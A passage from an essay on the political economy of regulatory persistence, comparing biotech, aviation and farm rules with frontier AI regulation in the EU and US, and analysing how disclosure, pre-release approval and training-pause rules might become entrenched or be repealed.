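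The NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978 and relaxed them much further in 1980 and 1982. Most experiments then needed no special approval or could take place in an ordinary laboratory. The theory of increasing returns predicts this kind of early reversal when few people have built anything around a rule. A university that had paid for a high-security laboratory had no reason to want the rule kept, because it could use the room for other work and save the running costs.

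New evidence also helped loosen the NIH guidelines. The usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in the human gut, and tests on mice suggested that a virus's genes were much less infectious when carried by these bacteria than the virus itself. Because the guidelines were easy to loosen, the government could start with strict rules and revise them as it learned more. In Zhao's example of an uncertain pollution limit, by contrast, it was better to wait because the limit could never be loosened.

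But the people who wanted looser rules were also well organised. Scientists knew exactly which experiments the guidelines delayed, whereas members of the public each had a small and uncertain stake in safety. More than a dozen bills in Congress in 1977 would have made controls on the research legally binding, but scientific societies campaigned against them and none passed. A public-choice economist could therefore describe the episode as a regulated group freeing itself from a rule that hindered its work.

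The pattern of changes partly supports the explanation based on evidence. The NIH relaxed its rules most for experiments that seemed harmless and kept strict precautions for work with dangerous organisms. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. Scientists who cared only about convenience would presumably have wanted looser rules, though they may have accepted some rules to avoid stricter ones from Congress.

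The rules loosened while public concern was falling, so public attention does not explain the timing well. Researchers, who had to follow the guidelines every day, never lost interest in them. Using guidelines instead of legislation probably mattered too, because the NIH could revise them without a vote in Congress. If Congress had passed one of the 1977 bills, the same evidence and lobbying might have taken much longer to change the rules.

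### Supersonic flight over land

Since 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Its proposal to replace the ban, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), traces the rule to public anger over test flights in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers at the time could not identify a level of sonic boom that people would accept, so the agency prohibited the speed that caused the booms. It acknowledged even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

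In some conditions, aircraft can now fly faster than sound without their shock waves reaching the ground, because at a suitable height and speed the atmosphere bends the waves away. The manufacturer Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. On 6 June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise standard. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline for repeal as 3 December 2025.

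The FAA missed that deadline. Its administrator did not sign a proposal until 30 June 2026, as AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) reported that day. The proposal would let aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the pressure from any boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew until 2003, produced nearly 2 pounds per square foot. The public had until 17 August to comment. On 25 August, DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in force and the new rule as pending.

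Congress has also moved towards repeal. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow such flights within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The House passed its bill by voice vote, which suggests little organised opposition. A law would be harder for a later administration to undo than an order or a regulation.

The lack of resistance fits an explanation based on declining attention better than one based on rents. Nobody had bought a valuable right that depended on the ban, and the proposal offers no compensation. The people with the most reason to object are those who would hear the booms, and the new standard is supposed to protect them.

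Renewed attention had not been enough to end the ban before, since officials had returned to supersonic policy several times before anyone ordered a repeal. The FAA asked for information on new supersonic noise rules in 1986, proposed take-off and landing limits in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead in developing supersonic policy. The FAA responded in part with a simpler procedure for test-flight permits in 2021, an example of layering that left the ban in place.

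Manufacturers are part of the explanation. The FAA held eight meetings with aircraft makers and trade associations in August 2025, and they supported a gradual move from a speed limit to a noise standard. For most of the history of the ban on supersonic flight over land, there was hardly any supersonic aircraft industry to lobby against it. The ban probably contributed to this, because an airliner that could not fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles would have attracted fewer buyers. A restriction can last a long time if it prevents the businesses that would oppose it from forming. A public-choice analysis limited to the groups defending a rule would miss this effect.

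Switching costs help explain the form of the proposal. Millions of people have chosen homes on the assumption that airliners will not produce sonic booms overhead, and plain repeal would have harmed all of them. The noise standard protects these expectations while allowing a new kind of aircraft. It also limits what the industry gains, since the FAA would still prohibit designs with a quieter boom that exceeded the new threshold.

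The change may be modest at first. The FAA does not expect this rule alone to prompt applications to certify new airliners, because it has not yet set standards for their noise at take-off and landing. The president's order requires final standards by June 2027. The agency estimates measurable savings of about $2.4 million, all from processing fewer special permits, and has not estimated what operators would spend to avoid booms. Any larger benefits would depend on aircraft that manufacturers have not yet sold in significant numbers.

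### Restrictions that survived similar pressure

The supersonic ban is on its way out and the other four restrictions have ended or been greatly reduced, so these cases cannot show how often restrictions end. They can also make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose 100 restrictions lose half their rents and the government repeals five of them. A study of those five would find falling rents every time, although only 5% of the restrictions with falling rents were repealed.

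Similar restrictions that survived provide a better test. The US Congress bought out peanut and tobacco quotas but kept the sugar programme, which also dates from the 1930s. Import limits protected sugar producers from much of the foreign competition that was undermining the other two programmes. This comparison supports the view that the loss of secure rents mattered, although sugar producers may also have had a stronger lobby.

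Britain considered switching to driving on the right in the late 1960s but decided that the change would be too expensive and dangerous. British cars had their steering wheels on the right, and the country's only land border was with Ireland, which also drove on the left. Britain therefore faced higher conversion costs than Sweden and had less to gain, so its decision fits the switching-cost explanation even if nobody lobbied to keep driving on the left.

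## Rules on frontier AI and their first reversals

Rules written specifically for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, date only from 2023, whereas tobacco quotas were 66 years old when Congress bought them out. Governments have already cancelled or postponed some of the AI rules. As of December 2026, the binding ones come mainly from the European Union and three American states.

### What the EU requires of model developers

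The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Those for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, began in August 2025. The current text, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

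The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties, but it has little legal force of its own. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act. The Commission can have the code rewritten without a vote in the European Parliament or the agreement of national governments, but changing the duties themselves would require both.

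### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Penalties go up to $1 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow.

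Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which makes developers hire an independent auditor to check their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) finds that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit, and that the three laws share definitions and core duties, apparently by design.

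Some stronger proposals failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state laws with earlier bills, including California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory audits but dropped them, and Illinois revived the idea within a year.

The American laws also cover fewer kinds of harm than the EU's. They deal with catastrophes, which state bills typically define as events causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, defends the states' modest approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

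Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with the EU's data-protection law. If they do, repealing one state's law might change little, because developers would still have to meet similar requirements elsewhere.

### What Congress has not passed

Some members of Congress want to override the state laws, but they have not agreed on a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from that year's budget bill. The vote is weak evidence of support for the three frontier laws, because no governor had yet signed any of them.

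President Trump then put pressure on the states without Congress, through an executive order of December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds. Dunne credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their AI legislation. But Colorado had already postponed its main AI law in August 2025, so the order was not the only pressure on these states. The frontier AI laws of California and New York survived, and Illinois passed its own seven months after the order.

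On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits by organisations licensed by a federal body. A safety group objected that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

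The override would be temporary, so it resembles the suspension of permanent farm law more than a repeal. Existing state laws would presumably become enforceable again after three years unless Congress extended the override.

Parts of the draft have moved separately. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill drawn from the draft, would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

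Senators are discussing a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text.

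In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed another framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Members of the new Congress have shown more interest in strict regulation, but Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that a strict bill would also have to survive a presidential veto.

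### Two repeals and a delay

Governments have reversed three major AI rules since January 2025.

| Rule | Legal form | Age at reversal | Had its duties begun? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's AI order | Executive order | Just under 15 months | Partly | Revoked |
| Chip-export "diffusion" rule | Agency regulation | 4 months | Mostly not | Withdrawn |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Law passed by Parliament and Council | 23 months | No | Postponed by 12 or 16 months |

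Only the rule with the firmest legal basis survived, but the comparison cannot show whether legal form was the reason. Both American rules ended because a president from the other party took office, and the EU had no equivalent change of government. All three reversals also came before companies had spent years complying, so they are poor evidence of how hard it would be to remove an established AI rule.

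President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The Commerce Department had proposed regular reporting in September 2024 but had never issued a final rule, so developers had few permanent arrangements to dismantle.

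The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up soon after the order, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS reports that the center now has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

The White House also took up rules on frontier AI again after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Officials considered a compulsory review of new models but in June settled on a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. Within 17 months of revoking Biden's order, the administration had restored part of what the order did, but not the duty to report. It acted because of a new model's capabilities, not because people who had relied on the old order had campaigned.

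The diffusion rule lasted even less time. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups, limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy, and controlled exports of the most capable models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, promised a formal notice later, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second group. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had opposed the rule from the start and stood to lose sales. Older controls on selling advanced chips to China stayed in place.

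### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's delay mostly concerns particular uses of AI, not the development of frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data and show that their systems meet the Act's requirements.

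The regulation of July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models' duties did not change, and National Law Review warned businesses not to treat the delays as a broad pause.

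The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a company would have to guess what counted as compliance and might have to redo the work later. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs significantly without justification.

Without new legislation, the AI Act's high-risk duties would have taken effect on schedule. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and on 16 June the European Parliament (2026) adopted the text it had agreed with national governments. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. The institutions that had passed the AI Act had to agree again to pass the delay, but the approaching deadline gave them a reason to hurry.

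The same regulation strengthened other parts of the Act by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and giving the Commission's AI Office sole authority over more of the systems built on general-purpose models. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. On this view, the EU postponed the duties without deciding whether they were worth having.

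### Who asked for the delay and who opposed it

In July 2025 the chief executives of nearly 50 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Within days a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period, but four and a half months later the Commission proposed its own delay. The executives eventually got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses and none for general-purpose models.

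*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes responses to the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted the duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. SME United, which represents small businesses, supported the link to standards. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology-industry association, also considered a delay necessary but preferred fixed dates, which the final regulation adopted.

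BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opposed the delay and thought the package containing it went far beyond targeted changes. Trade unions and civil-society groups had asked the Commission not to reopen the AI Act at all, because they feared a retreat from fundamental rights. In a consultation that closed in October 2025, NGOs and citizens had also disputed the need to change the timetable for the high-risk duties. Other critics objected that the Commission had not carried out a separate impact assessment. The Commission replied that its amendments were technical, although it estimated that the new timetable alone would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

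The critics had more success with the rest of the package. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register certain systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk. The final text kept this requirement in a simpler form. It also kept a weaker version of the duty to promote staff knowledge of AI, which the Commission had wanted to transfer to governments. But the latest starting dates in the final regulation are those the Commission had proposed.

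### Arguments from money already spent

The industry groups in Niestadt's briefing generally welcomed the proposal. Unlike the American power companies that defended the mercury rule after paying for equipment, none of these groups is reported as defending the August 2026 date to protect money its members had already spent. One likely reason is that, without standards, few companies knew what they needed to buy.

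Certification bodies had more reason to prepare early, because they need trained assessors before they can inspect others' systems. BSI (2026), a British-based certifier, told the Commission that it was already investing in AI expertise, procedures and technical capacity. It accepted a short delay but opposed tying the date to standards, which might arrive at any time. It warned that prolonged uncertainty would discourage investment and leave too few certifiers when the duties began. It also argued that a delay would postpone the Act's protections for the public.

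BSI's argument about investment is not the sunk-cost fallacy, because waiting adds new costs. A certifier that had hired 20 assessors at €100,000 a year each, and had no other work for them, would pay them about €2.7 million during a 16-month delay.

BSI also had future business to protect. It wanted certifiers to keep the power to test the data behind high-risk products, and it wanted independent assessment to become central to the oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. These measures might make AI safer, but they would also create more work for certifiers. BSI objected to an 18-month deadline for existing certifiers, including BSI, to seek approval under the AI Act, arguing that they needed flexibility to build their expertise.

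The final regulation included the fixed starting dates BSI wanted, but CCIA Europe had also asked for them, so the result does not show how much influence certifiers had. BSI had also asked legislators not to move products from the AI Act's main system of assessment to separate sectoral rules, but they moved machinery.

Some companies may avoid the high-risk duties for much longer than 16 months. A company that puts a system on the market before the new starting date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from launch. The exemption will be less useful to companies that need to redesign their software often.

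## Which mechanism would dominate for frontier AI

How hard it would be to remove an established AI rule probably depends on what the rule requires. Disclosure duties, approval before release and limits on training affect different people and give them different reasons to defend or oppose the rule.

| | Disclosure and incident reporting | Approval before release | Limit or pause on training |
|---|---|---|---|
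| Who invests because of the rule? | Developers, modestly | Developers, evaluators and the agency | Few people at first |
| Does the investment lose value on repeal? | Mostly not | Much of the evaluators' would | Little, and repeal would make idle chips useful again |
| Does the rule keep rivals out? | Hardly | Possibly | It may protect whoever is ahead |
| Must standards match across jurisdictions? | It saves money | It saves money | Almost essential |
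| What do firms expect? | Some version will last | Rules of some kind, perhaps less predictable ones | An early end, or a breach by another country |

Most of the entries for approval and training limits are predictions, because neither the United States nor the EU requires approval before each release, and neither has paused training.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

To comply with a disclosure law, a developer needs staff, records and legal advice. Much of this would keep its value after repeal, because a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals needs to know when its models fail. Some developers also publish information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research its AI systems perform, how well it can oversee AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power.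 A company that plans to keep publishing such figures would save little from repeal. It may also hope that a future law will adopt its measures, so that only its rivals would have to change their reporting.

Rents are unlikely to be important here. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can grow quite large before it has to meet them.

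Coordination is a stronger source of lock-in. The laws of California and New York are beginning to function as a national standard, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. Suppose a reporting system for one state would cost a developer $1 million a year, but a shared system for three states costs $1.2 million. If one state repealed its law, the developer might save only $100,000 a year. It would save $1.2 million only if all three laws ended, and only Congress could end them together.

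Developers therefore have little reason to fight disclosure laws state by state. They have more reason to ask Congress for a single federal standard, although even $1.2 million is trivial for a leading AI company. They would probably lobby more to stop stricter rules than to repeal these laws.

If a disclosure law lasts, it will therefore most likely be because of modest switching costs, with veto points and a lack of interest in repeal also helping. Moderate confidence in this explanation seems reasonable, since some of these laws exist and their costs are fairly easy to estimate, but New York's has not yet taken effect and no state has tried to repeal one. If these laws are repealed, it will probably be because a federal law with a common starting date replaces them.

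### How long compliance knowledge lasts

Experience of complying with a rule could create increasing returns, but in AI it may go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates AI models, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A test that took months to design may be too easy for the next model.

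Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on learning how to test its models. If a tenth of this knowledge goes out of date each year, the stock of useful knowledge will grow towards $100 million. If 60% goes out of date each year, the stock will never exceed about $17 million, however long the rule lasts. At the higher rate, the developer would find the rule about as easy to abandon in its twentieth year as in its third.

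Other parts of compliance become outdated more slowly. A legal definition of a "serious incident" can stay in contracts and insurance policies through many generations of models, and a company and an agency can keep using the same reporting channel for as long. If path dependence develops in AI regulation, it will more likely come from shared definitions and procedures than from knowledge of particular tests.

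Rapid obsolescence also means that developers must pay for testing repeatedly, which gives the firms they hire a recurring income and a reason to defend the rule.

### Approval before release

The evaluators' income would matter most if the law required approval before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a federal law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Under this law, the government could block a release, or the training of a new model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

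David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* makes the same charge against AI regulation in general, describing "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

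Fixed costs can create rents. An approval cost of $20 million per model would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the cost kept enough rivals away for the large developer to raise its prices by 1%, it would gain $100 million in revenue, or $80 million after paying for approval.

However, the size of the rent depends on which models need approval. If the law covers only models that cost at least $500 million to train, approval adds no more than 4% to the cost of entering the market, and a developer that can afford the training can probably afford the approval. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a rule that covers small developers than against one that covers only a few large ones.

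### Is it capture?

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slowdown. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture before.

Some of the November proposals are hard to explain as attempts to shield large companies from competition. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for careless harm even if it complied with every rule. This liability would threaten a rich company at least as much as a poor one.

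A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress the month before was friendlier to large developers. Under the terms described in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Developers could pay the evaluators who checked their models. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After several days of criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

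Sacks thinks such rules would burden small firms too heavily, while the safety advocates thought the draft was too lenient on large ones. Both could be right, because a law that required a lot of paperwork but rarely stopped a release would suit established developers very well. A rule can create rents even if the people who proposed it wanted only to prevent a catastrophe, so Amodei's sincerity matters less than it might seem.

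Approval rules could also protect a technical approach. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that the first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and can lobby for standards that favour their own methods. Later entrants then imitate these methods so that nobody can use the standards against them. For example, an approval test designed for today's language models might not work for a system built differently. Callander regards this kind of lock-in as pure waste, because nobody gains the practical experience that makes some other forms of path dependence useful. The argument is theoretical, but approval rules would be a good test of it.

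### The evaluators

Evaluators could come to defend an approval rule because they would lose most of their market if it ended. If five developers each released four models a year and paid $5 million to have each model evaluated, the market would be worth $100 million a year. That is small for the AI industry, but a few specialist firms might depend on it entirely.

The design of the system affects how much evaluators would have to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that Anthropic's draft did not require evaluators to have a licence, so they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Licensing might solve that problem, but if the government issued only a few licences, the holders could earn a rent by charging more than the work cost.

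Government testing would avoid creating this private interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a private testing industry from scratch. But the proposal would let a developer release its model if the centre missed a deadline, so an administration that disliked the rule could weaken it without repealing it, by cutting the centre's budget and staff.

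Developers may defend even a costly approval rule if they expect something worse without it. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that some AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now considered his case-by-case interventions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Like the appliance makers who feared a patchwork of state standards, these firms might still face regulation after a repeal.

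Rents are the most likely cause of lock-in for approval rules, particularly if the rules cover small developers or limit the number of evaluators. This judgment is fairly uncertain, because no such system has operated in the United States and small changes in scope could remove most of the rents. If rents are the cause, repeal would be most likely after start-ups and business customers organised against the rule, or after models the rule doesn't cover became good enough to take customers from approved ones. New York's taxi owners lost their rents in the second way, when competitors outside the medallion system took their customers.

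### Threshold drift

Whether unapproved models could compete depends heavily on how the law defines a frontier model. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

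The two figures are comparable only if they count the same things. California's definition includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, now accounts for a good deal of training, so leaving it out could have made Anthropic's figure misleadingly low. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes it. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall below the legal threshold.

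The law probably still applies to Anthropic itself. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, though its smaller models would not need the report California requires before a frontier model's release.

A fixed compute threshold could eventually miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in two years, and after that a developer could build its equal without crossing the threshold. Suppose also that a start-up doubles the computing it uses each year. If it trains a model with 10²⁵ operations today, it would cross the threshold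 within four years, when it may still be far behind the leaders.

Sacks is worried about the second problem. Anthropic's draft bill used a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) compares this threshold with leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap is often much smaller, since a model that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations is less than ten times above the threshold. If Congress raised the threshold to 10²⁷ to protect start-ups, it would exempt most of the models that one leading developer released in 2026.

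The direction of drift affects how long a rule is likely to last. If powerful models fall below the threshold, fewer companies have a reason to fight the rule, and it may survive but have little effect. If the rule covers more and more small companies, it gains opponents every year, which is a form of self-undermining feedback.

A different measure might not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool but identifies drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer could presumably stay within the limit and still make the model much more capable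 at that later stage.

### Who would want a pause to end

A limit on training differs from other AI rules because it stops companies from using computing capacity they have already bought or agreed to buy. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic could cancel a contract without penalty, a pause would remove both its need for the chips and its obligation to pay for them. Money it had to pay regardless would effectively be a sunk cost, but the chips would still be worth far more to a company that was allowed to train with them.

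Such commitments can determine which side a developer takes. Suppose a leading developer earns $30 billion a year before training costs and spends $20 billion on training, leaving a profit of $10 billion. During a pause, its existing models remain the best available and earn $25 billion.

| Position during the pause | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| The developer can cancel all its training costs | $25 billion |
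| It must still pay $18 billion of them | $7 billion |
| It must still pay $18 billion, but earns $9 billion by using the chips for customers | $16 billion |

The developer would make more than its usual $10 billion in the first and third cases, so it would have a financial reason to support the pause. In the second case, it would want the pause to end. A smaller rival with no leading model to sell would probably want it to end in every case. A pause can therefore give the leader a rent, at least while foreign developers also observe the pause.

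Chips intended for training could be put to other uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing that companies use to make models more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing goes to serving customers. Anthropic's commitments would come to about $90 billion a year if they ran evenly over ten years and consisted entirely of computing. A shift of that size would then mean finding other uses for about $41 billion of computing a year. Some of it would be easy to redirect while customers were short of computing power. But if every developer made the same shift at once, the price of AI services would fall.

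Pressure to resume training would probably grow during the first few years. Chips would get cheaper and researchers would keep having ideas, so with each year of the pause, companies could expect to build a better model when it ended. Opponents of the pause would also be rich and well organised from the start. Callander describes AI regulation as a race in which policy-makers try to learn what rules are needed before the industry becomes strong enough to block them. Unlike the ban on supersonic flight over land, a pause would begin after the industry had formed.

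Pressure to end the pause might not keep growing, and after five or ten years it might be weaker than in the first year. By then, contracts would have expired, investors would have moved their money, many researchers would have found other work, and companies would have built products around the models that already existed. The pause might then resemble other old restrictions that nobody was trying to remove.

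### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause meant to be short could become a lasting ban. Barnett contrasted earlier moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, with those that governments later turned into indefinite bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. On this view, campaigners who ask for a pause without saying how it should end may get a much longer one than they want. Barnett also expected a long pause to need increasingly strict global enforcement, because better chips and algorithms would make it easier to break.

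One reply is that cloning is a misleading comparison, because few companies stood to make money from cloning people, while many of the world's largest companies have committed heavily to AI. The size of those commitments makes a pause more likely to end early than Barnett's examples suggest, though a permanent pause is still possible.

A second reply is that a pause should last as long as the danger does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would aim to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. This gives it a purpose and a condition for ending, which partly answers Barnett. But experts might disagree for decades about whether the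 condition had been met. Aviation regulators had a similar difficulty with sonic booms.

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that China is too close behind for the United States to slow down alone for very long, and concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement. Such an agreement would depend on adaptive expectations, with each government holding back while it expected the others to do so. Evidence of one secret training run could change all their plans within weeks.

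Falling compute requirements would make that evidence harder to find. As backslashN notes, many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can build powerful models with less compute than expected, inspectors will have to monitor more clusters. A pause might then remain formally in force while some countries ignored it.

In its first years, a pause would probably depend on veto points and continued public support rather than on rents or switching costs. A rent for the leading developer could help protect the pause, and switching costs might matter later, once other businesses had adapted to it. This forecast warrants low confidence because no industry this large and fast-growing has faced a comparable restriction. The pause would most likely end through an early reversal or a series of higher limits, and enforcement would probably lapse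 if another country broke the agreement.

A waiting period would provoke less opposition than a pause. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and that a qualified agency be able to lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates from modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Developers could still sell the new model during the wait, so they would have much less reason to seek repeal. They would lose more by waiting if AI systems came to do most of the research.

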